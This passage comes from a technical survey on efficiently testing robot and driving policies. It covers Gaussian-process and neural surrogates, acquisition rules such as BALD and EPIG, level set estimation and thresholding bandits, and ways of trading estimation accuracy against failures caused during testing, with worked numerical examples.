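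After $t$ trials, let $y$ be the observed scores minus the prior mean, $K$ the matrix of covariances between tested conditions, $k(x)$ the vector of covariances between those conditions and $x$, and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise in a single trial. The prediction for condition $x$ is the prior mean plus $\mu_t(x)$, and its variance is $\sigma_t^2(x)$:

$$\mu_t(x)=k(x)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y,\qquad \sigma_t^2(x)=k(x,x)-k(x)^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}k(x).$$

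For example, suppose a robot is scored from 0 to 10 on each trial. Before testing, the tester expects a score of 5, give or take 2. The length scale for table height is 1 inch, and the noise variance is 0.4. The robot scores 9 with the table at 1 inch and 7 at 3 inches, and the tester wants to predict its score at 2 inches.

The prior variance is 4. Heights one inch apart have covariance $4e^{-1/2} = 2.43$, and heights two inches apart have $4e^{-2} = 0.54$. By symmetry, both trials get the weight $2.43/(4 + 0.4 + 0.54) = 0.491$. The scores were 4 and 2 above the prior mean of 5, so the prediction is $5 + 0.491 \times 6 = 7.9$. Its variance is $4 - 2 \times 0.491 \times 2.43 = 1.62$, which gives a standard deviation of 1.27. At 5 inches, far from both trials, the prediction is 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.98, so the tester has learned almost nothing about that height from the trials.

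The formula for the variance doesn't include the scores. If the robot had scored 9 and 1, the prediction at 2 inches would have been 5.0 with the same standard deviation of 1.27, even though such a large difference between nearby heights should make the tester less sure. The scores affect the uncertainty only if the tester uses them to refit the kernel.

Pass-or-fail outcomes complicate this because a normal variable can take any value, while a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. The usual remedy is to let the Gaussian process describe a hidden quantity $f(x)$ and set the failure probability to $\Phi(f(x))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The posterior then has no exact formula. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) approximate it numerically in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. The remaining uncertainty also depends on the outcomes, so the tester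 can no longer calculate it in advance.

The prior variance also matters because it determines which failure probabilities are treated as likely before testing. With $s^2 = 1$, all failure probabilities are equally likely. With $s^2 = 10$, the value in one of their experiments, there is only a 40% prior chance that the failure probability is between 5% and 95%. That suits classification, where most inputs have a clear label, but it could mislead a tester whose policy fails 10% or 30% of the time.

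### Neural networks as surrogates

Neural networks can learn which conditions resemble one another instead of relying on a kernel. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same trials from different random starting points and uses the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. A mixture density network predicts a distribution of scores as a blend of bell curves. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses two bell curves because robots tend either to fail completely or to make reasonable progress. For pass-or-fail tasks, its network predicts a single success probability.

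Their network also reads a description of each task, so that success at picking up an apple raises its predicted success at picking up an orange. An off-the-shelf language model overemphasized nouns and grouped tasks by object, so they gave most of the weight to the verb. How a network measures similarity is therefore also an assumption, though a less visible one than a length scale.

### Uncertainty that testing can't remove

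A tester may be unsure about the next outcome because the failure probability is unknown, or because the policy behaves randomly. More trials reduce only the first kind of uncertainty. Consider three conditions in which the model gives the next trial a 50% chance of failure:

- After thousands of trials, the tester knows that the policy fails half the time. Another trial teaches nothing.
- The tester has no idea of the failure probability, and every value is equally likely. A trial yields 0.28 bits of information about it.
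- The policy always behaves the same way in this condition, but the tester doesn't know which way. A single trial settles the matter and yields one full bit.

The outcome of a trial can be hard to predict because the tester has too little data (ignorance) or because results vary even when the same condition is repeated (noise). A tester who always chose the condition with the least predictable outcome would not distinguish between the two and might keep testing a noisy condition forever. The surrogate therefore has to estimate ignorance and noise separately. A Gaussian process represents ignorance with $\sigma_t^2(x)$ and noise with $\sigma_n^2$. In an ensemble, the disagreement among networks measures ignorance, and the spread that each network predicts measures noise.

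With only one trial per condition, it is hard to distinguish randomness from the effect of the condition. Liao and colleagues treated their robot's randomness as negligible, but the error of every surrogate levelled off above zero, which they suggest may partly reflect random behaviour or inconsistent scoring. Their Gaussian process also learned fastest when they set a minimum noise level. Anwar and colleagues ran three trials each time they selected an experiment, which gives some direct evidence of randomness.

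### Choosing the next trial

An acquisition function scores how useful a trial in each condition would be. The best function depends on whether the tester wants to map performance across conditions or estimate a single average.

| Acquisition function | Tests the condition where | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Largest posterior deviation | $\sigma_t(x)$ is largest | A map with no large errors anywhere |
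| Integrated posterior variance | A trial most reduces the average of $\sigma_t^2$ over a chosen set of conditions | A map with small typical errors |
| BALD | The outcome would reveal most about the model's parameters | A map in which every candidate condition matters |
| EPIG | The outcome would reveal most about the outcome in a randomly drawn target condition | A map that is most accurate in common conditions |
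| Variance of the average | A trial most reduces the variance of $\sum_i w_i f(x_i)$ | The average in deployment |

BALD stands for "Bayesian active learning by disagreement". A condition's BALD score is the entropy of its predicted outcome, a measure of unpredictability, minus the average entropy that would remain if the tester knew the model's parameters. The values in bits in the list above are BALD scores. For a Gaussian process with equal noise everywhere, the score is $\tfrac12\log(1+\sigma_t^2(x)/\sigma_n^2)$, so BALD picks the condition with the largest posterior standard deviation.

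Neither rule accounts for whether the policy will ever meet the condition, so a tester using BALD on a driving policy might run all the trials in sandstorms, even if the policy will never drive in one. Bickford Smith and colleagues give an example in which a tester cares only about conditions between 0 and 1 on some scale but runs trials at $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$. They prove that as $M$ grows, the BALD score of these trials goes to infinity, while the information they provide about the conditions of interest goes to zero. In an experiment with 100,000 candidate inputs, BALD chose extreme ones and did much worse than random selection.

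Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures how much a trial is expected to reveal about outcomes in conditions drawn from a target distribution. The tester chooses this distribution, which can be the operational profile. The tested conditions can differ from the target conditions, so a tester could use trials on a closed track to learn about public roads. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) notes that for a Gaussian process with normally distributed noise, the gain doesn't depend on the outcome, which makes EPIG easier to compute.

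Liao and colleagues nonetheless got their best results from BALD with a deep ensemble. This is consistent with the failures above, because their candidates were exactly the configurations they wanted to map.

Using the operational profile as EPIG's target still doesn't make it the right rule for the average failure rate. The difference is easiest to see with variances. In a Gaussian process, a trial in condition $x$ reduces the profile-weighted integrated variance and the variance of the average by, respectively,

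$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,k_t(x,x_i)^2}{\sigma_t^2(x)+\sigma_n^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\,k_t(x,x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_t^2(x)+\sigma_n^2},$$

where $k_t$ is the covariance that remains after $t$ trials. The expression for the average squares the weights, so rare conditions matter much less. If the four driving conditions shared no evidence, minimising the weighted variance would make trials proportional to $\sqrt{w_i}\,\sigma_i$ instead of Neyman's $w_i\sigma_i$. Of 400 trials, snow would get 68 instead of 23 and clear days 80 instead of 158. The standard error of the average would be 1.01 points instead of 0.88, in exchange for a better estimate in snow.

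### How fast the uncertainty falls

If the kernel is fixed and the noise is normal, a tester can plan every trial and calculate the remaining uncertainty before running the first one. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, supply the main tool for bounding it. They show that the information $T$ trials provide about $f$ is

$$I_T=\frac12\sum_{t=1}^T\log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)}{\sigma_n^2}\right).$$

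Let $\gamma_T$ be the most information that any $T$ trials could provide, and let $s_T$ be the largest posterior deviation in any condition after $T$ trials. Suppose the tester always tests where the deviation is largest. Deviations never rise as trials accumulate, so every $\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$ is at least $s_T$, and every term in the sum is at least $\log(1+s_T^2/\sigma_n^2)$. The total can't exceed $\gamma_T$, so

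$$\frac T2\log\left(1+\frac{s_T^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)\le\gamma_T,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s_T^2\le\sigma_n^2\left(e^{2\gamma_T/T}-1\right).$$

When conditions are similar, later trials partly repeat information from earlier ones, so $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$ and the bound approaches zero as $T$ increases. Iwazaki and Takeno (2025), in *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits*, prove a bound with the same rate, $s_T\le4\sqrt{\sigma_n^2\gamma_T/T}$ once $T\ge6\gamma_T$, and extend it to noise that differs between trials.

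The growth of $\gamma_T$ depends on the number of factors $d$ and the smoothness of performance. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020) shows that $\gamma_T$ grows at most as $(\log T)^{d+1}$ for the squared exponential kernel. For the rougher Matérn kernels, whose parameter $\nu$ sets the smoothness, it grows at most as $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, ignoring logarithms. The bound on $s_T$ then falls as $T^{-\nu/(2\nu+d)}$. With $\nu = 2.5$, halving this bound takes about 5 times as many trials for one factor, 16 times for five and 64 times for ten, compared with 4 times to halve the standard error for a single condition.

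With five factors, $(\log T)^6$ exceeds $T$ until about 24 million trials, so the logarithmic rate without its constants gives no useful guarantee for a realistic test. A tester can do better by calculating $s_T$ directly from the planned trials.

### From posterior deviations to confidence bands

A small posterior standard deviation is useful only if the true performance lies within a known number of standard deviations of the prediction. Srinivas and colleagues show that if $f$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process, the true performance is within $\sqrt{2\log(N/\delta)}$ standard deviations of the prediction in all $N$ conditions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 100,000 conditions and 95% confidence, that is 5.4 standard deviations on either side.

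A policy's performance isn't a random draw, so other results treat $f$ as fixed and assume that its norm is at most $B$. The norm measures how sharply $f$ varies relative to what the kernel leads one to expect. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits*, prove that in any one condition, $f$ exceeds the prediction by more than

$$\left(B+\frac{R}{\sigma_n}\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)}\right)\sigma_t(x)$$

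with probability at most $\delta$, where $R$ bounds the size of the noise. The same limit holds below the prediction. With $B = 2$, $R = \sigma_n = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is 4.4.

This result holds only if earlier outcomes don't influence which conditions the tester chooses. Testing where the deviation is largest meets this requirement if the kernel is fixed, but refitting the length scales after each trial breaks it. An older band allows adaptive choices and covers every condition at once, but its multiplier grows with the information gain. At a gain of 20, the multiplier in the same example is 8.9. Vakili and colleagues leave open whether the narrower band remains valid under adaptive choices.

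In practice $B$ is the harder problem. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that there is currently no way to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge, and that wrong bounds led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) points out that even with the right family of kernels, the true function may have no finite norm if the length scale is wrong.

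### When performance falls off a cliff

The bound on $s_T$ follows from the kernel and the chosen conditions, so it holds regardless of how the policy performs. If the kernel is wrong, the reported uncertainty still shrinks just as fast, even though the actual error may not shrink.

Suppose that the robot, modeled with the same prior and length scale, can't reach an object once the table is more than 2.4 inches high. It scores 10 at 2 inches and 0 at 3 inches. For 2.5 inches, the model predicts 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.59. The true score is 0, more than eight standard deviations away and outside even the 5.4-deviation band. The sudden drop also distorts predictions at other heights. At 1.5 inches the model predicts 10.7, above the maximum score, because a smooth curve that drops steeply between two points tends to overshoot on either side.

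Refitting the kernel to these scores would shorten the length scale and widen the uncertainty near the cliff. But a standard kernel has one length scale per factor, so refitting would also widen the uncertainty at heights where performance is steady, and the tester would need more trials there. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) instead widens the error bound to cover a range of length scales, which helps if the range includes one short enough for the cliff. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) assumes a limit on how fast performance can change instead of using the norm, but a true cliff breaks that assumption as well.

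If engineers know where performance is likely to drop sharply, such as at the limit of the robot's reach, the tester can fit a separate model on each side of that boundary. If they don't, the tester has to find the boundary first. The tester can also set aside some randomly chosen trials and check how many outcomes fall outside the model's 95% prediction intervals. If the model is right, five or more of 20 outcomes would fall outside their intervals only about 0.3% of the time. This check detects a model that is wrong across much of the space, but if a sharp drop affects only 1% of conditions, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 random trials will include those conditions.

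## How can a tester find the conditions in which a policy is reliable enough?

An operator deciding where a car may drive needs to know which conditions are reliable enough more than the exact failure rate in each one. Level set estimation is the problem of finding the conditions where an unknown quantity, here the failure probability, lies above or below a threshold. The tester sorts conditions into reliable, unreliable and undecided, and runs the next trials in undecided ones. Conditions are undecided either because their failure probability is close to the threshold or because they have barely been tested.

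### Sorting conditions with confidence intervals

Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, introduced an algorithm called LSE that does this with a Gaussian process. After $t-1$ trials, the model predicts a value $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ for condition $x$ with standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$, which gives the interval

$$Q_t(x)=\left[\mu_{t-1}(x)-\beta_t^{1/2}\sigma_{t-1}(x),\ \ \mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t^{1/2}\sigma_{t-1}(x)\right].$$

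The parameter $\beta_t$ sets the width. The true value should lie in every interval computed so far, so the algorithm keeps only their overlap, which runs from $l_t(x)$ to $u_t(x)$. If the model describes the failure probability, $h$ is the threshold and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, each round works as follows:

1. Label a condition unreliable if $l_t(x)+\epsilon>h$.
2. Otherwise, label it reliable if $u_t(x)-\epsilon\le h$.
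3. If neither rule applies, leave it undecided and compute its ambiguity, $a_t(x)=\min\{u_t(x)-h,\ h-l_t(x)\}$.
4. Run the next trial in the undecided condition with the largest ambiguity, and update the model.

A condition stays undecided while its ambiguity, the distance from the threshold to the nearer end of its interval, exceeds $\epsilon$. Labels are final, and testing ends when no condition is undecided.

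The table applies the rules to the driving policy with a threshold of 10% and a tolerance of two percentage points. To keep the arithmetic simple, it treats the conditions as separate and uses ordinary 95% intervals for a proportion.

| Condition | Failures / trials | Interval | Ambiguity (points) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 1 / 100 | 0.0–5.4% | | Reliable |
| Rain | 20 / 200 | 6.2–15.0% | 3.8 | Undecided |
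| Night | 12 / 40 | 16.6–46.5% | | Unreliable |
| Snow | 2 / 5 | 5.3–85.3% | 4.7 | Undecided |

The next trial is in snow. If the car fails, the interval becomes 11.8–88.2% and the tester can classify snow as unreliable after only six trials, although the tester still has little idea how often the car fails there.

Rain is much harder because its true failure probability is exactly 10%. If the estimate stays near 10%, the interval has to shrink to two percentage points on either side, which takes about 860 trials. A tolerance of one point would take about 3,460 trials, and with no tolerance the tester could keep testing forever.

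LSE guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every condition it labels reliable has a failure probability of at most $h+\epsilon$ and every condition it labels unreliable has one of at least $h-\epsilon$. The guarantee holds if performance is a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process, the noise is normal, and $\beta_t=2\log(N\pi^2t^2/(6\delta))$ for $N$ conditions.

A bound on the number of trials follows from the information gain $\gamma_T$. The ambiguity of a tested condition is at most half the width of its interval, or $\beta_t^{1/2}\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. If no prior variance exceeds 1, the squared deviations $\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)$ add up to at most $2\gamma_T/\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})$ over $T$ trials, where $\sigma_n^2$ is the noise variance. The largest ambiguity never rises, so $T$ times its final square can't exceed $\beta_T$ times that sum. Every condition therefore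 has a label once

$$\frac{T}{\beta_T\gamma_T}\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2\log(1+\sigma_n^{-2})}.$$

Halving the tolerance takes at least four times as many trials under this bound.

With 10,000 conditions and 95% confidence, the theorem requires intervals that extend 6.6 standard deviations on either side by the 100th trial. Gotovos and colleagues used 3 in their experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results. They mapped algae levels in Lake Zurich and internet delays around the world, and LSE did clearly better than always measuring where the model was least certain.

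They also tried choosing 30 measurements at a time, which needed only slightly more measurements and cut the travel distance on the lake to less than a sixth. A tester could do the same when changing conditions is slow, for example when each new table height means rebuilding a robot's workspace. The algorithm updates the model's uncertainty after each choice, as if the trial had already taken place. Simply picking the 30 highest scores doesn't work well because they tend to cluster in one place.

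### The straddle heuristic and separate arms

An older rule, the straddle heuristic, dates from 2005. It tests the condition with the largest value of

$$1.96\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)-|\mu_{t-1}(x)-h|.$$

This equals the ambiguity if the tester uses only the latest interval and sets $\beta_t^{1/2}$ to 1.96. The rule came without a theoretical guarantee, but Gotovos and colleagues found that it performed about as well as LSE.

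The straddle score is still popular, and Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, extend it to problems with up to 1,000 factors, where searching the whole space for the best next trial is slow. They use the score to place small boxes where the boundary seems to run, fit a separate Gaussian process in each box, and use the score again to choose trials inside. Their accuracy guarantee applies to the space outside the boxes. This is most of the space, but it excludes the areas where labels are hardest to get right.

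If the conditions share no information, the problem becomes a thresholding bandit. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam, in which every arm above the pass mark succeeds, whereas finding the best arms is a contest. Their algorithm, APT, has a fixed budget and always tests the condition with the smallest

$$\sqrt{n_i}\,\big(|\hat p_i-h|+\epsilon\big),$$

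where $n_i$ is the number of trials so far and $\hat p_i$ is the observed failure rate. The number of trials in a condition thus ends up roughly proportional to $1/\Delta_i^2$, with $\Delta_i=|p_i-h|+\epsilon$. The difficulty of the whole problem is $H=\sum_i\Delta_i^{-2}$. Locatelli and colleagues prove that APT's chance of a wrong label falls exponentially in $T/H$ for $T$ trials, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant in the exponent once $T$ is large.

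For the driving policy with $h=0.10$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, $H$ is about 2,609, and rain accounts for 2,500 of it. Of 400 trials, APT would aim to run about 383 in rain, 13 on clear days, 3 at night and 1 in snow. Yet either label for rain counts as correct, because its failure probability is within $\epsilon$ of $h$. The tester can't know this in advance, and finding out takes nearly all the trials. The bound is uninformative for 400 trials, since it doesn't fall below 1 until about 330,000.

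A larger tolerance reduces the waste. With $\epsilon=0.10$, the split becomes about 280, 78, 31 and 11. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (2019) points out that the best tolerance depends on how many trials are available. When trials are scarce, a large tolerance keeps APT from using too many on a condition too close to the threshold to classify, but when trials are plentiful, it leaves close conditions undertested. *LinearAPT* (2024) adapts the approach to conditions that share features, as in the linear models described earlier.

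### Wrong approvals and wrong exclusions

A tester can wrongly approve a condition in which the policy fails too often, or wrongly exclude one in which it is reliable enough. If the tester excludes rain, the operator loses a fifth of all trips. Approving rain when the failure probability there is 20% would lead to 400 takeovers in 10,000 trips, twice the limit for rain. LSE and APT both treat the two errors alike.

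The usual accuracy measure, the F-score, also treats the two kinds of error alike. It combines precision, the share of approved conditions that are truly reliable, with recall, the share of truly reliable conditions that the tester approves. A map with 90% precision and perfect recall has an F-score of 0.947, the same as a map with perfect precision and 90% recall, even though only the first approves unreliable conditions. The score also counts every condition equally, however rarely it occurs.

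A tester can be more cautious by lowering the threshold $h$. LSE may approve a condition with a failure probability of up to $h+\epsilon$, so a tester with a firm limit of 10% and a tolerance $\epsilon$ of two percentage points can set $h$ to 8%. Approved conditions then stay within the limit, but LSE may exclude conditions with failure probabilities between 6% and 10%.

Another is to approve a condition only when there is strong evidence for it, so that undecided conditions count as excluded. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) look for the largest region that passes the threshold with high probability, and choose the trial expected to enlarge it most. For separate pass-or-fail conditions, suppose every failure probability is equally likely at the start and approval requires a 95% chance that the true value is below 10%. A condition then needs 28 successes in a row, or 45 trials if one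 of them fails. About a quarter of the time, clear days would miss approval after 28 trials because of a single failure. (A strict approval rule limits errors in the final map, but it doesn't limit the harm that trials do along the way.)

### What one pass-or-fail result says about other conditions

The straddle score and LSE's ambiguity depend only on what the tester already knows about the condition they would test. With a look-ahead rule, the tester calculates how each possible result would change the labels. This calculation is easy for normally distributed scores, but as the previous section explained, the Gaussian process has no exact update for pass-or-fail outcomes. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, found that the tester doesn't need the full update, because there is an exact formula for the updated probability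 that a condition lies on one side of the threshold.

The formula is an application of Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_q$ be the current probability that condition $q$ is reliable, $F$ the probability that the next trial, in condition $x$, fails, and $Z$ the probability that both are true. Then

$$\pi_q\text{ after a failure}=\frac{Z}{F},\qquad \pi_q\text{ after a success}=\frac{\pi_q-Z}{1-F}.$$

$Z$ is the chance that two correlated normal variables both fall below given limits, and a computer can calculate it quickly. The correlation comes from the kernel, so a result at $x$ affects the estimate for every condition that is similar to $x$ under the kernel.

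For example, suppose that a car has a 50% chance of failing its next trial in heavy rain and a 50% chance of being reliable in light rain. The hidden performance values in the two conditions have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. $Z$ is then 0.154. Before the car has driven in light rain, one failure in heavy rain lowers the chance that it is reliable in light rain to 31%, and one success raises it to 69%. If the correlation were zero, the chance would stay at 50% after either result.

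A local look-ahead rule counts only the improvement in the tested condition, while a global one adds up the improvements across all conditions. Letham and colleagues compared eight strategies over 280 runs each on artificial problems with two, six and eight factors, and on a model of human vision fitted to 1,000 responses from one of the researchers. With two factors, every level-set rule beat quasi-random testing, which spreads trials evenly, and straddle was among the best. Two of the global rules did well on all the problems, but straddle and both local rules did much worse than quasi-random testing on the eight-factor problem and no better than it on the vision model.

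The local rules failed because they kept testing extreme conditions. A Gaussian process is least certain at the edges of the space, where a point has neighbours on only one side, and a trial there provides little information about the rest of the space. On the six-factor problem, one local rule ran 99% of its trials near an edge, compared with 55% for one of the best global rules and 47% for quasi-random testing. Pass-or-fail results make this worse because each one is so noisy that the uncertainty at an edge hardly falls after a trial.

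Letham and colleagues recommend that every study include a random or quasi-random baseline, and a tester with many factors has good reason to do so. But Letham and colleagues mostly set their thresholds at 75% correct answers, so their results are less informative about policies that rarely fail.

### Requirements for perception systems

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, compared Gaussian processes with thresholding bandits on an engineering question: how accurate do a machine's cameras and image software have to be for the whole system to be safe? Each condition is a combination of perception characteristics, and a simulator shows whether the complete system fails. They studied two systems:

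| | Balancing a pendulum | Avoiding aircraft collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Errors in measured angle and speed | Two measures of how detection falls with distance, and field of view |
| Conditions | 21 × 21 = 441 | 21 × 21 × 8 = 3,528 |
| Failure | Tilting 45 degrees or more | A near mid-air collision |
| Highest acceptable failure probability | 10% | 30% |
| Simulations to establish the true region | 4.41 million | 35.28 million |

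All methods approved a condition only if the model gave at least a 95% chance that its failure probability was below the threshold.

The Gaussian process had to run a fixed number of simulations each time it tested a condition. With 100 simulations per test, the estimates were too noisy to classify conditions near the boundary, and the method wrongly excluded many of them. With 5,000, it was accurate but slow. At a failure probability of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 simulations and 0.4 with 5,000. The thresholding bandit could run one simulation at a time and concentrate on promising conditions, but it did not use results from neighbouring conditions to estimate a condition's reliability.

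Katz and colleagues therefore combined the two in a smoothing bandit. Like the bandit, it counts successes and failures, but it also adds a fraction of the results from similar conditions to each condition's count. On the pendulum, it identified most of the safe region after 500 simulations, about 0.011% of the number used to establish the true safe region. The other two methods needed about 5,000 simulations to do the same. After 2,000 simulations, the smoothing bandit had wrongly classified two conditions as safe.

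A version that also learned how far to share results needed the fewest simulations and kept precision above 95% in five runs of each method on both problems. The comparison favored the Gaussian process, because the team had tuned its length scale with a search that would be impractical on larger problems.

When conditions share trial counts, a condition can be approved before it has been tested. If each of four neighbouring conditions has eight successes and no failures, and each result counts for 0.9, the condition between them gets 28.8 successes, which is enough for approval. The learned version shares less where failure rates change quickly, but only after trials have revealed the change. The selection rule also stops testing a condition once it is approved, so a mistaken approval can persist. Even without sharing, a condition with a 12% failure probability has about a 3% chance of succeeding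 in all of its first 28 trials.

### When some conditions can't be settled

A rule that stops only when every condition has a label may never stop, as rain shows. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, make "too close to call" a possible final answer. For each condition, the model gives the probability that the true value is above the threshold, below it, or within a margin around it. The condition gets whichever label is most probable, and the chance that this label is wrong is

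$$r(x)=1-\max\{\Pr(\text{above}),\ \Pr(\text{below}),\ \Pr(\text{within the margin})\}.$$

The tester runs the next trial at the condition $x$ with the largest $r(x)$, the chance that the label for $x$ is wrong, and stops when the sum of $r(x)$ over all conditions is at most 1%. The chance that at least one label is wrong can't exceed that sum, so if the model is right, all the labels are right with probability at least 99%.

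Under this rule, testing can end without deciding whether rain passes. If the margin is two points on either side of the threshold and the other conditions are already settled, establishing that rain is too close to call would take about 1,500 trials. The rule also guarantees a minimum F-score, which is $180/190$, or 0.947, if 90 conditions pass and 10 are too close to call. A cautious operator would exclude those 10 from the conditions treated as reliable.

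On three test functions and on measurements of impurities in silicon, the usual rule often used up the budget without stopping. The new rule stopped once the F-score had levelled off. An alternative rule, which stops when the estimated F-score reaches 0.95, sometimes stopped too early, when the true score was below 0.95. In these experiments the choice of where to test made little difference, and straddle did no better than testing wherever uncertainty was largest. This conflicts with the results from Lake Zurich, so the advantage of testing near the boundary evidently depends on the problem.

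Ishibashi and colleagues set the margin from the number of trials the tester is willing to run on a condition that can't be settled, and they used five. Five works for fairly precise measurements, but for pass-or-fail trials near a 10% failure rate it would give a margin of roughly 40 points on either side, which is too wide to be useful. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (2025) uses a different rule, which stops testing when the expected relative error in the estimated region is small enough. A relative measure helps when the region is tiny, because missing all of it would be only a small error in absolute terms.

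### Sharp boundaries

The Gaussian-process methods above can misplace a boundary where performance changes suddenly, as it did for the robot that can't reach above 2.4 inches. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) studies simulators whose output jumps. If a failure probability jumps from 2% to 40%, there is no condition where it equals 10% for a method to find.

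One method records only which side of the threshold each result falls on, and fits a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a dividing surface between the two groups. It then generates many candidate conditions along the estimated surface and tests a well-spread subset, to avoid repeatedly testing the same part of the boundary. In the robot example, a tester who ignores the size of the scores can keep testing the midpoint between the highest success and the lowest failure. Starting from a success at 2 inches and a failure at 3, five trials locate the limit to within about 0.03 inches.

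One test simulates a ball that rolls to rest in one of two valleys, depending on three factors. Straddle did well at first, but in 200 repetitions with up to 250 simulations each, it never reached an F-score of 0.97, while the classifiers did. On a model of a genetic switch with four factors, the Gaussian-process methods never reached 0.95.

These simulators always give the same output for the same condition, so a single run shows which side of the threshold a condition is on. One run per condition could also be enough for a robot as repeatable as the one Liao and colleagues tested. But if a language-model agent fails at random, one success doesn't show that its failure probability is below 10%, and the tester might need 28 or more trials to label each condition. Betti and colleagues also warn that their method refines boundaries that the initial trials have found and may miss a separate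 region elsewhere. For example, it could miss a small patch of black ice inside an otherwise reliable region if none of the first trials landed on it.

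## How much accuracy must be given up to reduce harm during testing?

The most informative trials are often the most likely to fail. Neyman allocation puts 106 of the driving policy's 400 trials at night or in snow, although those conditions make up only a tenth of deployment. The tester should expect about 52 failures, compared with 24 in 400 trials that follow the operational profile. To limit this harm, the tester can assign a penalty to each failure or cap the total.

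### A price for each failure

Suppose every trial costs 1 unit and a failure adds 20 more, for repairs, delays and the risk to people nearby. The expected cost of a trial in condition $i$ is then $c_i = 1 + 20p_i$, which is 1.2 on a clear day, 3 in rain, 7 at night and 11 in snow.

With a total budget $B$, the tester wants to minimise $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2/n_i$ subject to $\sum_i c_i n_i = B$. An extra unit of money spent in condition $i$ lowers the variance at the rate $w_i^2\sigma_i^2/(c_i n_i^2)$. As with Neyman allocation, the best split makes this rate the same in every condition, which gives the rule already mentioned for unequal costs and the smallest possible variance:

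$$n_i \propto \frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{c_i}},\qquad V_{\min}=\frac1B\Big(\sum_i w_i\sigma_i\sqrt{c_i}\Big)^2 .$$

*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) describes this rule as standard stratified-sampling theory. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026) applies it to database queries, where some groups of records take more resources to sample than others.

For the driving policy, the rule divides 400 trials into 221, 120, 48 and 11. The table compares this plan with three from earlier sections. Errors are standard errors of the average failure rate, in percentage points.

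| Plan | Failures in 400 trials | Error with 400 trials | Trials for an error of 0.88 | Failures in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 52 | 0.88 | 400 | 52 |
| Price of 20 per failure | 34 | 0.94 | 460 | 39 |
| Fixed in proportion to deployment | 24 | 1.08 | 601 | 37 |
| Random trips from deployment | 24 | 1.20 | 737 | 45 |

In 400 trials, penalizing failures reduces them by a third compared with Neyman allocation but makes the estimate 7% less precise. With 60 more trials, a tester can match the accuracy of the 400-trial Neyman allocation and still have 13 fewer failures.

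There is a limit to how far this can go. For any plan that fixes the number of trials in each condition, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum_i n_ip_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{n_i}\Big)\ \ge\ \Big(\sum_i w_ip_i\sqrt{1-p_i}\Big)^2 .$$

For the driving policy, the expected number of failures multiplied by the variance of the estimate is at least 0.00282. Reaching a standard error of 0.88 percentage points therefore requires at least 36 expected failures, however many trials the tester runs. Halving the error would raise that minimum fourfold.

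The plan that reaches this minimum has $n_i$ proportional to $w_i\sqrt{1-p_i}$. When failures are uncommon, this is close to the operational profile, so the fixed proportional plan needs only 37 failures. Neyman allocation uses fewer trials but produces more failures, so a tester who cares far more about harm than about the number of trials has little use for adaptive allocation.

At moderate penalties, the tester still has to learn the $p_i$, which now determine both the variances and the costs. The zero-variance trap also remains, even for conditions where $c_i$ is small. The cost $c_i$ can include anything that grows with the number of trials, but not the cost of switching between conditions.

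### Weighing outcomes against errors

Erraqabi, Lazaric and colleagues (2017), in *Trading off Rewards and Errors in Multi-Armed Bandits*, combine the two aims in a single score. Let $q_i$ be the fraction of trials in condition $i$, $\mu_i$ the average reward there, $K$ the number of conditions, and $\kappa$ a weight between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. The aim is to maximise

$$f(q)=\kappa\sum_i q_i\mu_i-\frac{1-\kappa}{K}\sum_i\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{q_i}} .$$

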